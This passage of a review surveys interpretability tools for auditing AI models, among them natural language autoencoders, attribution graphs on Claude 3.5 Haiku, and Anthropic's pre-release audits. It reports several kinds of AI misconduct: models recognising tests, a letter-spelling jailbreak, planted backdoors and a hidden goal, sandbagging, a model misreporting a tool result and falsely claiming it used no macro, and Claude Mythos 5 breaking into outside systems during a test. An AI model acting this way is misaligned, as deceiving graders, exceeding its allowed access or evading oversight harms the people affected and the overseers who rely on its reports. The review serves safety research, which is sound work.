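Researchers disagree about whether training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased during standard NLA training, although the explanations also became more useful for predicting behaviour. Their alternative, which rewards a description for identifying the range of activations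 that would fit it, curbed the increase.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had a language model reward true claims in the explanations and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the explanations substantially more accurate, but doing it throughout made them vague. Bazzani and Mossing also found that a better reconstruction doesn't always mean a more useful explanation. With longer training, NLAs got worse at revealing how a model had solved a maths problem, even as their reconstructions kept improving.

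In their tests, how useful the NLA explanations looked depended on the baseline. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small model, to judge when a book was written or what a writer's native language was. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the text itself. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. A developer that wanted these facts could give the text to a better model, though there may not be one when the model under audit is the best available.

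An NLA also generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so it becomes impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Explanations that anyone can check

De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, proposed an alternative in November 2026 that avoids descriptions. Their system, called a MAEM, receives a direction v and writes example texts that should produce activations pointing the same way. It scores a text x by its best-matching token:

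score = the highest value of cos(v, hₜ) over all tokens t in x

Here hₜ is the original model's activation at token t. If v is (3, 4) and a two-token text gives the activations (4, −3) and (4, 3), the cosines are 0 and 0.96, so the text scores 0.96. Anyone with the original model can check the score by running the text through the model once (a forward pass), without needing a second model to judge whether a description is accurate.

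The researchers compared a MAEM with an NLA on steering vectors for 334 concepts from AxBench. A language model saw eight texts from each method and had to pick the right concept out of ten. It was right 95.8% of the time with the MAEM, 92.8% with the NLA, and 61.4% with the best matches from a search of 10 million tokens of web text. On vectors for 119 behaviours, the MAEM scored 83.7% and the NLA 85.7%. The two methods performed about equally well, and the MAEM's texts were a quarter as long.

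The test closest to an audit used small backdoors. One made the model produce the words "rage, hate, destroy" after any mention of Norway. Both methods were given the direction that detects the trigger. When the trigger was an ordinary word, 69% of the MAEM's texts named it, compared with 49% of the texts found by search. When it was a three-digit code, the rates were 0% for the MAEM and 5% for search. These figures use whichever sign of the direction worked better, which an auditor wouldn't know. With both signs included, the MAEM's success rate on word triggers fell to 35%.

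A forward pass confirms that a text activates a direction, but the auditor still has to work out which part of the text's content is responsible. A story about a violinist in Oslo might activate the direction because of the music or because of Norway. Bolukbasi and colleagues had this problem when they labelled neurons in BERT, and writing new examples reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. The auditor also needs a direction to start from. A backdoor this simple has one direction for detecting the trigger and one for producing the response, but a goal that develops during ordinary training may not be confined to so few directions.

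### Are planted goals easier to find?

All of these games use model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to be flawed. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a planted behaviour may be easier to find than one that arises by itself. They cite Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. A goal that emerged from months of varied training might be spread more widely, and there might be no documents that name it.

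Many models with planted goals also don't hide them well. In January 2026, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* that a person working with an auditing agent had caught three models trained to sabotage Anthropic, without wrongly flagging two harmless ones. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing.

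Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues' red team was trying to fool auditors, whereas no one designs an accidental flaw to escape detection. The team trained Cedar to underperform automatically, so Cedar never had to reason about when to fail. A model that planned its own underperformance might reveal the plan in its written reasoning, although it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its real abilities.

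AuditBench gives some idea of how much the method of planting affects an audit's chance of success. Averaged over the tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest, although both types had the same 14 behaviours. Nobody knows which type is closer to a model that has developed a goal by itself.

Another problem with white-box tools is that they can only find what the model represents. Taylor and colleagues think Cedar may have lacked a clear concept of itself as underperforming, and that probes might work better on a model that had one. They also suggest that a real sandbagging model might not represent its behaviour as deceptive. A probe for deception would then have nothing to detect, and deception wouldn't appear in an accurate description of the model's activations.

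## What have attribution graphs shown about production models?

An auditor who finds a suspicious feature still has to work out what the model does with it. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method for following the steps between a prompt and the model's next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), published the same day in March, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released to customers the previous October. Defenders of the field cite this work because it studies a commercial model and addresses problems such as jailbreaks and invented facts.

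### From a prompt to a graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features influenced which others, and the output, on one prompt. Making and checking one takes six steps:

1. Train a transcoder to stand in for the model's neuron layers.
2. Use it to build a replacement model for one prompt.
3. Calculate how much each feature influenced later ones.
4. Prune the parts that had little influence on the output.
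5. Group similar features.
6. Test the resulting explanation by changing features in the real model.

Whereas an SAE rebuilds an activation from itself, a transcoder predicts the output of a neuron layer from that layer's input, so its features can replace the neurons. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer version, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

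f_k = JumpReLU(E_k x_k)

ŷ_m = D_1→m f_1 + D_2→m f_2 + … + D_m→m f_m

Here x_k is the activation entering layer k, f_k holds the strengths of that layer's features, and ŷ_m is the predicted output of layer m. E and D are tables of learned weights, and JumpReLU sets any value below a learned threshold to zero. As with an SAE, training penalises both errors and the use of many features. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

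The predictions are imperfect, so the researchers add the missing amount at each point as an "error node", which has no interpretation. They also copy the real model's attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier words, and hold them fixed. The replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the real model on that prompt.

With attention fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

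influence of s on t = (strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

Suppose a "Texas" feature receives 4 × 0.5 = 2 from a "Dallas" feature, 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from a "state" feature, and 0.3 from an error node. Its total input is 3.5, and 57% of that comes from "Dallas". If "Texas" supplies 40% of the input to a feature that promotes the word "Austin", then "Dallas" contributes 57% × 40%, or about 23%, of that feature's input through "Texas". Adding up each node's contributions over every route to the output shows which nodes matter most.

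Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%. The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers group features by hand. In one graph, they treated three features as one that responded to the word "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalization.

The last step is necessary because the replacement model might reach the same output by a different method from the real model. Researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the real model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the design of these experiments nearly guarantees the predicted effect on the next feature. Effects on features further along, and especially on the model's output, are better evidence.

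### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The attribution graph contained evidence of two steps and of a shortcut. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin", but Dallas also had a direct connection to "Austin".

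When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Haiku named other states' capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

They then traced the same question about Oakland to find features for California. In the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still said "Dallas", so a memorised sentence can't explain the new answer. Swapping in features for places that aren't US states also worked, but sometimes required a stronger intervention.

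Researchers had already found two-step recall in other models without attribution graphs. Someone who suspected that the model used Texas as an intermediate step could check with a probe for US states. Researchers can also find the step from city to state by examining ordinary neurons, without training a transcoder.

### A jailbreak that spells out a word

One jailbreak gives Haiku four words whose first letters spell "bomb", then asks it to put the letters together and explain how to make one. Haiku refuses a direct request immediately, but here it writes the word, starts a sentence of instructions, and refuses only in the next sentence.

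Lindsey and colleagues give three reasons for the delay. Before Haiku writes the word, separate features promote each letter without any feature for bombs, so nothing triggers a refusal. Once it has written the word, Haiku represents both a bomb and a request for instructions but doesn't connect the two. By the time it connects them, it is partway through a sentence, which it tends to finish before refusing.

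The evidence is strongest for the second part. Strengthening a feature that represents making a bomb, just after Haiku had written the word "bomb", could make it refuse immediately. Strengthening features that represent bombs in general raised the chance of refusal to at most 6%.

The evidence for the third part is harder to interpret. Switching off features for the start of a new sentence made Haiku refuse more directly when its attention patterns were held fixed, but Haiku kept complying when they were free to change. An important part of the mechanism therefore depends on attention, which the graph doesn't explain.

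Some of the practical findings required only the model's outputs. The researchers sampled alternative continuations and found that Haiku almost always finished the sentence once it had begun listing ingredients. They also found that asking it not to use punctuation made the jailbreak somewhat more effective. A developer could have tried this without a graph, although the researchers got the idea from one. A probe for harmful requests might have shown that Haiku hadn't recognised the danger, but not that it had failed to connect two things it already represented.

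### Invented facts

Haiku answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but when asked the same question about Michael Batkin, it replies that it can't find a record of him. The graphs suggest that Haiku declines to answer by default. "Can't answer" features activate in any conversation with a user, and features for familiar people and known answers suppress them.

When the researchers activated the known-answer features while Haiku answered the question about Batkin, it named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing those features for the question about Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty.

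The same mechanism helped explain an error that the researchers hadn't induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for familiar people were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. Haiku seems to have taken the familiar name as evidence that it could answer correctly.

But activating the features for unfamiliar names wasn't enough to make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

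Ferrando and colleagues had already used SAEs to find features for known and unknown names, and shown that steering with those features could cause refusals or invented answers. The graphs added an account of how such features interact. A developer who only wants a warning about invented answers could train a probe on labelled examples. The graph is more useful for predicting where the errors will occur, since it suggests they will involve famous people about whom the model has learned few details.

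### Arithmetic that doesn't match the written steps

Haiku adds 36 and 59 correctly. When asked how, it describes the method taught in schools, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. But the graph showed one group of features estimating the rough size of the answer while another computed that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, which together gave 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, so only the last digit changed.

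The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active outside explicit arithmetic problems. In one academic citation, it helped Haiku predict the year 1995 from a journal's volume number, 36, and the date of its first volume. Replacing it with a feature for adding 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Safety researchers are more concerned about reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because people may rely on it to monitor the model. Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples:

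- Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it doing the calculation it described.
- It had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.
- It had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said that the final answer was 4. Haiku worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine.

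Suppressing the features for 4, 5 or division by 5 moved Haiku away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the answer that the user suggested, Haiku's reasoning consistently arrived at the new number in the cosine problem but kept the correct value in the square-root problem.

Changing the hint is enough to expose the dishonest reasoning, and earlier researchers had used the same kind of test. The graph adds the intermediate steps, but it doesn't explain why Haiku attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor looking for an unknown problem wouldn't have.

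### Planning a rhyme

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. The rabbit features also influenced earlier words in that line, such as "like". The researchers had expected Haiku to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word.

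Suppressing "rabbit" led Haiku to end the line with "habit" instead. The researchers then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time, usually rewriting the rest of the line to fit. In the carrot poem, steering worked only at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined, so Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack some of the features.

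Planning matters for safety because a model that can plan without writing its plan down could also scheme without alerting people who read its reasoning. The planning case study is also the one in which the graph most clearly changed the researchers' minds.

Researchers can study the same behaviour with simpler tools once they suspect it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses a probe to find places where the coming rhyme is readable. It then replaces the activation at each place with one from a poem with a different rhyme and checks whether the output changes. This second test is needed to show that the model uses the information, because changing the activation can have little effect even where the rhyme is readable.

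*What's the plan?* (2026) uses steering to study rhyming in two open models. In Gemma 2 9B, an SAE feature for words that rhyme with "night" is also active at the line break, one of the two places where steering can change the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B isn't active there. Both papers came out after the work on Haiku, so they show that simpler tools can confirm planning, but not that anyone would have thought to look for it without that work.

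### The model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also traced the model that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained to exploit errors in reward models. They trained a separate transcoder with 10 million features on text that included the invented documents about those errors.

One feature represented the errors described in the documents. The researchers gave the model 100 short questions and statements laid out as a conversation with an assistant, and the feature was active in all of them. It was active in only one when they removed the layout. Their interpretation is that training had tied the hidden goal to the model's role as an assistant. The graphs linked this feature and several related ones to the model's odd habits, and suppressing them all made three of those habits much rarer:

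| Prompt | Habit | Normal rate | Rate with features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a one-line poem | Adds a rhyme about the poem | About 48% | About 12% |
| List top law schools | Reminds the user to call the emergency services | 42% | 6% |
| List top law schools | Encourages the user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. Here the goal features had only a weak effect, and most of the influence came from ordinary cooking features that promoted chocolate directly. The model was trained on this habit, but not on adding rhymes about poems or mentioning the emergency services. This distinction could help a developer, because training away a specific habit like recommending chocolate might leave the general goal in place.

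But the researchers knew the goal when they started, and the transcoder had been trained on documents that described it. In the blind audits, searching the training data was often enough to find the goal. Researchers also don't need a graph to check which features are active in every conversation, only a dictionary of features. The graph added an explanation of how the goal led to particular behaviours.

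### Translation, medicine and refusals

The remaining case studies are less closely tied to safety but show the range of behaviours the method can handle. In one, Haiku used many of the same features to give the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. When the researchers replaced the features for opposites with features for synonyms, it gave a synonym in the right language each time.

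One prompt described a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain. Features for pre-eclampsia became active even though the prompt didn't name the condition, and Haiku suggested asking about problems with vision. When researchers suppressed those features, Haiku suggested asking about loss of appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder problem.

Haiku also refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which produce a toxic gas when mixed. The researchers looked at connections across many prompts and found that features for specific dangers fed into more general features for harmful requests. They suggest that the model learned about the dangers in its early training on text, and that later training connected them to refusals.

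### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those explain only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

One cause is the transcoder's errors. By a standard measure, the largest transcoder for Haiku left about 22% of the neuron layers' output unexplained. The problem gets worse on unusual text. When a user's request for malware was written in scrambled spelling, Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had caused the refusal. An auditor would often need to understand how a model responds to this kind of prompt.

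Holding the attention patterns fixed hides other mechanisms. In one test, Haiku correctly chose answer B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", which doesn't explain how Haiku knew that 1945 was right. Lieberum and colleagues had made more progress in explaining how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions by studying attention heads directly. Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could even be a step backward for understanding induction heads, because it shows which word the model copied but not why.

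The graphs also include only active features, but sometimes a model's behavior depends on a feature being inactive. To explain why Haiku invented answers, the researchers had to compare questions about known and unknown people and choose for themselves which inactive features to examine.

Each graph covers a single prompt, so a graph of 36 + 59 shows how the model added those two numbers but not its general method for adding. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode discussed this limit in a joint review. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry, somewhat like the small network that Nanda's team studied. Attribution graphs of addition instead show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. According to the review, transcoders can "shatter"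 a geometric structure into pieces like these.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well the graphs predict the effects of changing a feature. Over 20 prompts, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. In a broader test on a small research model, the effects of a change were similar in the replacement model and the real one after one layer, but the differences grew quickly over the following layers. The graphs are therefore better at identifying important features than at predicting the exact effects of changing them.

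Lindsey and colleagues write that if a safety audit using the method found nothing, this would be only modest evidence that the model was safe, because there is a significant chance that the method would have missed a problem.

### Replications on open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments on Haiku because they don't have its weights, but they can test the method on open models. Anthropic released a free library for this, which Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built during an Anthropic fellowship. By the time of the joint review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia. Lin (2025) announced in *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* that users could also run interventions there.

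According to the joint review, several groups built their own versions of the method and reproduced many of the original findings. Most of this work was on small models, and the behaviours were often less interesting than Haiku's.

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* is a stricter test because researchers had already worked out much of the circuit by hand. The task is for GPT-2 small to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a plausible year. Those researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress years before it.

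Using a transcoder, Goodfire found relevant features without the hand-designed experiments of the earlier study, but the picture was messier. One of the most influential features promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire also found a feature that responded to contrasts such as "pros and cons" and promoted even numbers after odd ones. The researchers chose all these features from one prompt, and think combining several prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

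The largest replication is Hanna and Ameisen (2026), *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, which studied planning in five Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. They say a model is planning only if it represents a future word in a way that causes it to write that word, and the representation also shapes the words that lead up to it.

In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is". If it is going to say "accountant", the next word has to be "an". The two smallest models always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that required it. Suppressing the features for the planned word made the models worse at choosing "an". Multiplying those features by five fixed many errors, whereas multiplying random features didn't help.

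Rhyming couplets gave a weaker result. The larger models rhymed more than half the time and often identified a rhyme in advance, but even they seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. So not all language models that can rhyme seem to plan whole lines as Haiku does. But when Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a chosen word in prose, larger models were better at both kinds of planning.

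Other groups have extended the method to images. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to a version of Gemma that reads both pictures and text, although human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in FLUX.1, a model that generates images. It also compares transcoders with SAEs of the same design and number of features. The transcoders reproduced the neuron layers' output about as well or slightly better in all six tests.

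Researchers have also worked on the known weaknesses of attribution graphs. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* published a method for adding attention to the graphs and a toy example of how a transcoder can misrepresent a model's mechanism. Neuronpedia (2026) later added graphs from the research group OpenMOSS that also trace attention. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to reduce manual grouping of features, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) is an open library for training cross-layer transcoders and making graphs.

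### Do the graphs answer the critics?

The work on Haiku largely answers the criticism that researchers study only toy models. Haiku was a product with real users, and its developers have practical reasons to care about jailbreaks and invented facts. Some of the explanations were also hard to guess in advance, whereas Casper had said that explanations of earlier circuits were not.

The charge still applies to the choice of prompts. The researchers picked short prompts by hand, and most contained one clear step to explain. Lindsey and colleagues reported that the method worked on about a quarter of prompts, which avoids one problem with selective publication because readers can see that failures are common. But nobody knows whether the method works on the prompts that matter most for safety, and it didn't work on the scrambled malware request.

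Neither paper compares attribution graphs with another way of reaching the same conclusions, so the results don't rebut the criticism that mechanistic tools aren't competitive. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools such as probes can often test a hypothesis once someone has it. They argue that thinking of the right hypothesis will often be the hardest part, especially as models become more complex, and that graphs help with this. They believe their case studies revealed mechanisms they wouldn't have guessed, but they call this a subjective judgement. They didn't write down their guesses beforehand or run a blinded comparison.

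The researchers' argument is strongest for rhyme planning, where the graph contradicted what they expected. It is weaker for the written arithmetic, where changing the hint exposes the problem, and for the hidden goal, which they already knew about.

The method may also save time. Lindsey and colleagues report that an experienced person can sometimes spot the main mechanism in under ten minutes, and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours when the method works. If failed attempts also took two hours, each satisfying explanation would take about eight hours at a one-in-four success rate, not counting experiments to confirm it. That is far less than the months researchers spent on the circuit in Chinchilla.

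Those hours don't include training the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder for a 9-billion-parameter model would take about 3,800 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip. A developer could spread that training time over thousands of prompts, but someone with a single question about a model would probably do better to start with prompts and probes.

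## Have the tools changed how a real model was handled?

Attribution graphs explained some of what Claude 3.5 Haiku did, but only after customers were already using the model. A developer who studies a model before release, or after an accident, needs findings they can act on, for example by repairing the training data, replacing a test or delaying the release. Anthropic has published the most detailed studies of this kind, beginning with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

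### A model that recognised its tests

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, describes what the company believed was the first pre-release audit of a leading language model's internals. The audit focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

One test put models in 100 invented scenarios, called honeypots, that tempted them to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence against themselves. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved in none, but in over 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Sonnet 4.5 might be better behaved, or only better at noticing tests. Discarding the transcripts that mention a test wouldn't settle which, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its output.

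The researchers first looked for changes inside the model later in training. They trained an SAE on the model's middle layer, ran the same prompts through an early version and the final one, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown. On the honeypots, the feature whose activation had grown most responded to fake or suspicious content. Features for machine-generated text, fictional content and discussions of AI safety also reached the top ten on at least one test. For the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the features couldn't have been responding to the model's own remarks about tests.

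A simpler method pointed the same way. It compares the scores that two versions of a model give to each possible next word, and exaggerates the difference:

amplified score = final + α × (final − earlier)

If the earlier version scores a word at 1 and the final version scores it at 3, setting α = 1 gives 5. The exaggerated model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often sooner. This method uses the models' outputs, not their activations. Sonnet 4.5's written remarks about tests had also become more frequent during training, so there was already reason in its behaviour to suspect what the SAE confirmed.

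### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

To estimate how Sonnet 4.5 would behave if a scenario seemed real, the researchers steered it away from 14 directions that might represent evaluation awareness. Ten were SAE features, and the other four came from pairs of short prompts. One of those four was the activation at the end of "The following is a fictional scenario" minus the activation at the end of the same sentence with "real" instead of "fictional".

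| Test | How often Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a test | Misbehaviour without steering | Misbehaviour with steering | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 8–9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

Most of the 14 directions in this experiment produced misbehaviour between 0% and 5% of the time, and the highest result was 8–9%. The usual summary, that misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%, uses that highest result, and the highest of several noisy results tends to overstate the true rate. If every direction caused misbehaviour 5% of the time, and the results were independent, there would be about an 85% chance of at least one of the 14 reaching 8%. The experiment is good evidence that the true rate without evaluation awareness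 is above zero, but it doesn't measure that rate.

Any strong disturbance might make a model misbehave, so the researchers also steered with ten random SAE features. These reduced the remarks about tests less than the other vectors did and caused no misbehaviour. The random vectors had the same length as the other SAE vectors, so they are a fair control for those but a weaker one for the prompt-pair vectors, which varied in length.

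Steering might also have suppressed something besides evaluation awareness. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without writing any reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual when a Claude model misbehaves on such prompts without steering. Anthropic acknowledges the steering may have impaired the model's reasoning. The company also couldn't rule out that some directions mix evaluation awareness with ethical behaviour, but thought this less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad conduct.

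The researchers therefore checked whether the features were related to the model's behaviour without steering. They ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each honeypot. Among the transcripts that didn't mention a test, the activity of four of the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. Evaluation awareness may have influenced the model's behaviour, but these features explained little of the variation.

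The audit probably did not need an SAE for the steering. In another set of longer conversations, two of the most disruptive directions were the SAE feature for fake or suspicious content and the direction from a pair of prompts contrasting fictional and real scenarios. Subtracting one short prompt's activations from another's takes much less compute than training an SAE. When Anthropic later audited Claude Opus 4.6, it again used prompts to build steering vectors for evaluation awareness. The SAE was more distinctively useful for ranking the changes inside the model without anyone having to name a concept first.

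### Did the audit change a decision?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team uses the Sonnet 4.5 audit as the motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Supporters say that Anthropic's safety tests had stopped working and that interpretability repaired them. The strongest version of this account is that the tests had been measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment.

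Anthropic drew the narrower conclusion that evaluation awareness explained only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement, because even under the most effective steering, the final model misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4.1. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to steering and sometimes did worse than Sonnet 4, which suggests that later training had improved the model's behaviour in other ways. Anthropic found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had grown, although it warned that this was weak evidence. It suspected that recognising a test might just remind the model of its ethical principles.

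The audit changed how much Anthropic trusted a test score. It gave the company a reason to build more realistic tests, and Anthropic recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. But Anthropic still judged the model very likely to be one of the most trustworthy available, and released it. Nothing in its account of the audit suggests that the findings led it to retrain the model or delay the release.

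Anthropic distrusted some test results for the next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, because of what the model wrote and how similar the tests were, without measuring activations. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation for withholding the full results of a test suite about blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 had often written that it was in a test. Because the suite consisted of variations on three scenarios, Anthropic expected the model to recognise the other tests too, even when it didn't say so.

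Evaluation awareness remains a problem. In the 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use, though this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Steering helped researchers estimate how much evaluation awareness affected one model's behaviour, but it didn't give them tests that a model can't recognise.

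### Tracing faults in Claude Opus 4.6

The pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6 gives a clearer example of a finding a developer could act on. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated this with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which translate activations into text.

In one case, the prompt mentioned vodka, which might have explained why the model answered in Russian. But the NLA's explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Across five transcripts that switched to five different languages, the explanations mentioned the language of the coming answer well in advance and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to persistently represent the user as a non-native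 English speaker.

This suggested that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. The researchers then found such examples in the training data, a specific fault that a developer can repair.

An engineer might have found the same fault without an NLA. A Russian answer to an English prompt closely resembles the bad data, and ordinary language-detection software could search for such pairs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues didn't compare the two methods, so their example shows that an NLA can lead to a correct diagnosis, but not that one was necessary.

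They also investigated why Opus 4.6 misreported a tool's result. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. An automated behavioural audit had already found this habit but hadn't explained it.

The NLA's explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did. The NLA's explanations mentioned deception only when the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive.

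The distinction could affect how a developer fixes the model. If the model relies on its own arithmetic, the developer might train it to report when its answer differs from its tools' output. A model that plans to mislead users would need a different fix. But the attribution graph traced only how the model reached 491, so it doesn't establish whether the model intended to deceive.

Another example comes from the audit of Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code) in a script. It used one anyway and added a line saying it hadn't. The NLA's explanations described the line as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work. A reviewer could see the macro and the false statement in the script, but the NLA added evidence about the model's purpose, which is harder to check.

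### Measuring suspicions that a model doesn't express

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to measure evaluation awareness in Opus 4.6. They selected 50 random tokens from each of its transcripts, generated an explanation of the activation at each token, and had a language model judge whether any explanation showed that Opus thought it was being tested. They counted a transcript as showing evaluation awareness if at least one explanation did.

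On ten of 16 tests of alignment or ability, more than 5% of transcripts counted as positive by this measure. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it was in a test. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from Anthropic employees using Claude for programming counted as positive, and both were conversations about designing tests.

Nobody can directly observe what a model believes about its situation, so the researchers tested their measure by making changes that ought to affect that belief. The measure rose when they steered the model towards evaluation awareness and fell when they steered it away. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts in 11 tests to sound more like real requests. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The measure was equal or lower on every rewritten test, though some of the differences were small enough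 to be noise.

The result gives developers a way to compare two versions of a test and choose the more convincing one. It doesn't tell them how strongly the model suspects a test. The score depends on how many tokens the researchers sample and how often the judge makes a mistake:

share of transcripts counted = 1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

Here p is the chance that one explanation counts as positive, and the calculation assumes the 50 explanations are independent. If mistakes alone make p 0.1%, about 5% of transcripts will count as positive. But if p is 1% because that share of explanations correctly shows evaluation awareness, the measure will still miss about 60% of the transcripts. On one blackmail test, the measure found less evaluation awareness than the model had expressed in writing, because the random tokens often didn't include the relevant passage.

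Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test might also work, as might a linear probe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this but give two reasons to prefer an NLA to asking, neither of which counts against a probe. When asked, the model can draw new conclusions from the whole transcript, and it may not answer honestly.

### Did Mythos 5 believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and published a longer assessment. Each test asked a model to find secret information on the computers of a fictional company. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

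The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

In its first account, Anthropic largely accepted those statements and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and its conduct reckless. Most of the evidence for the revised view came from experiments that didn't use activations.

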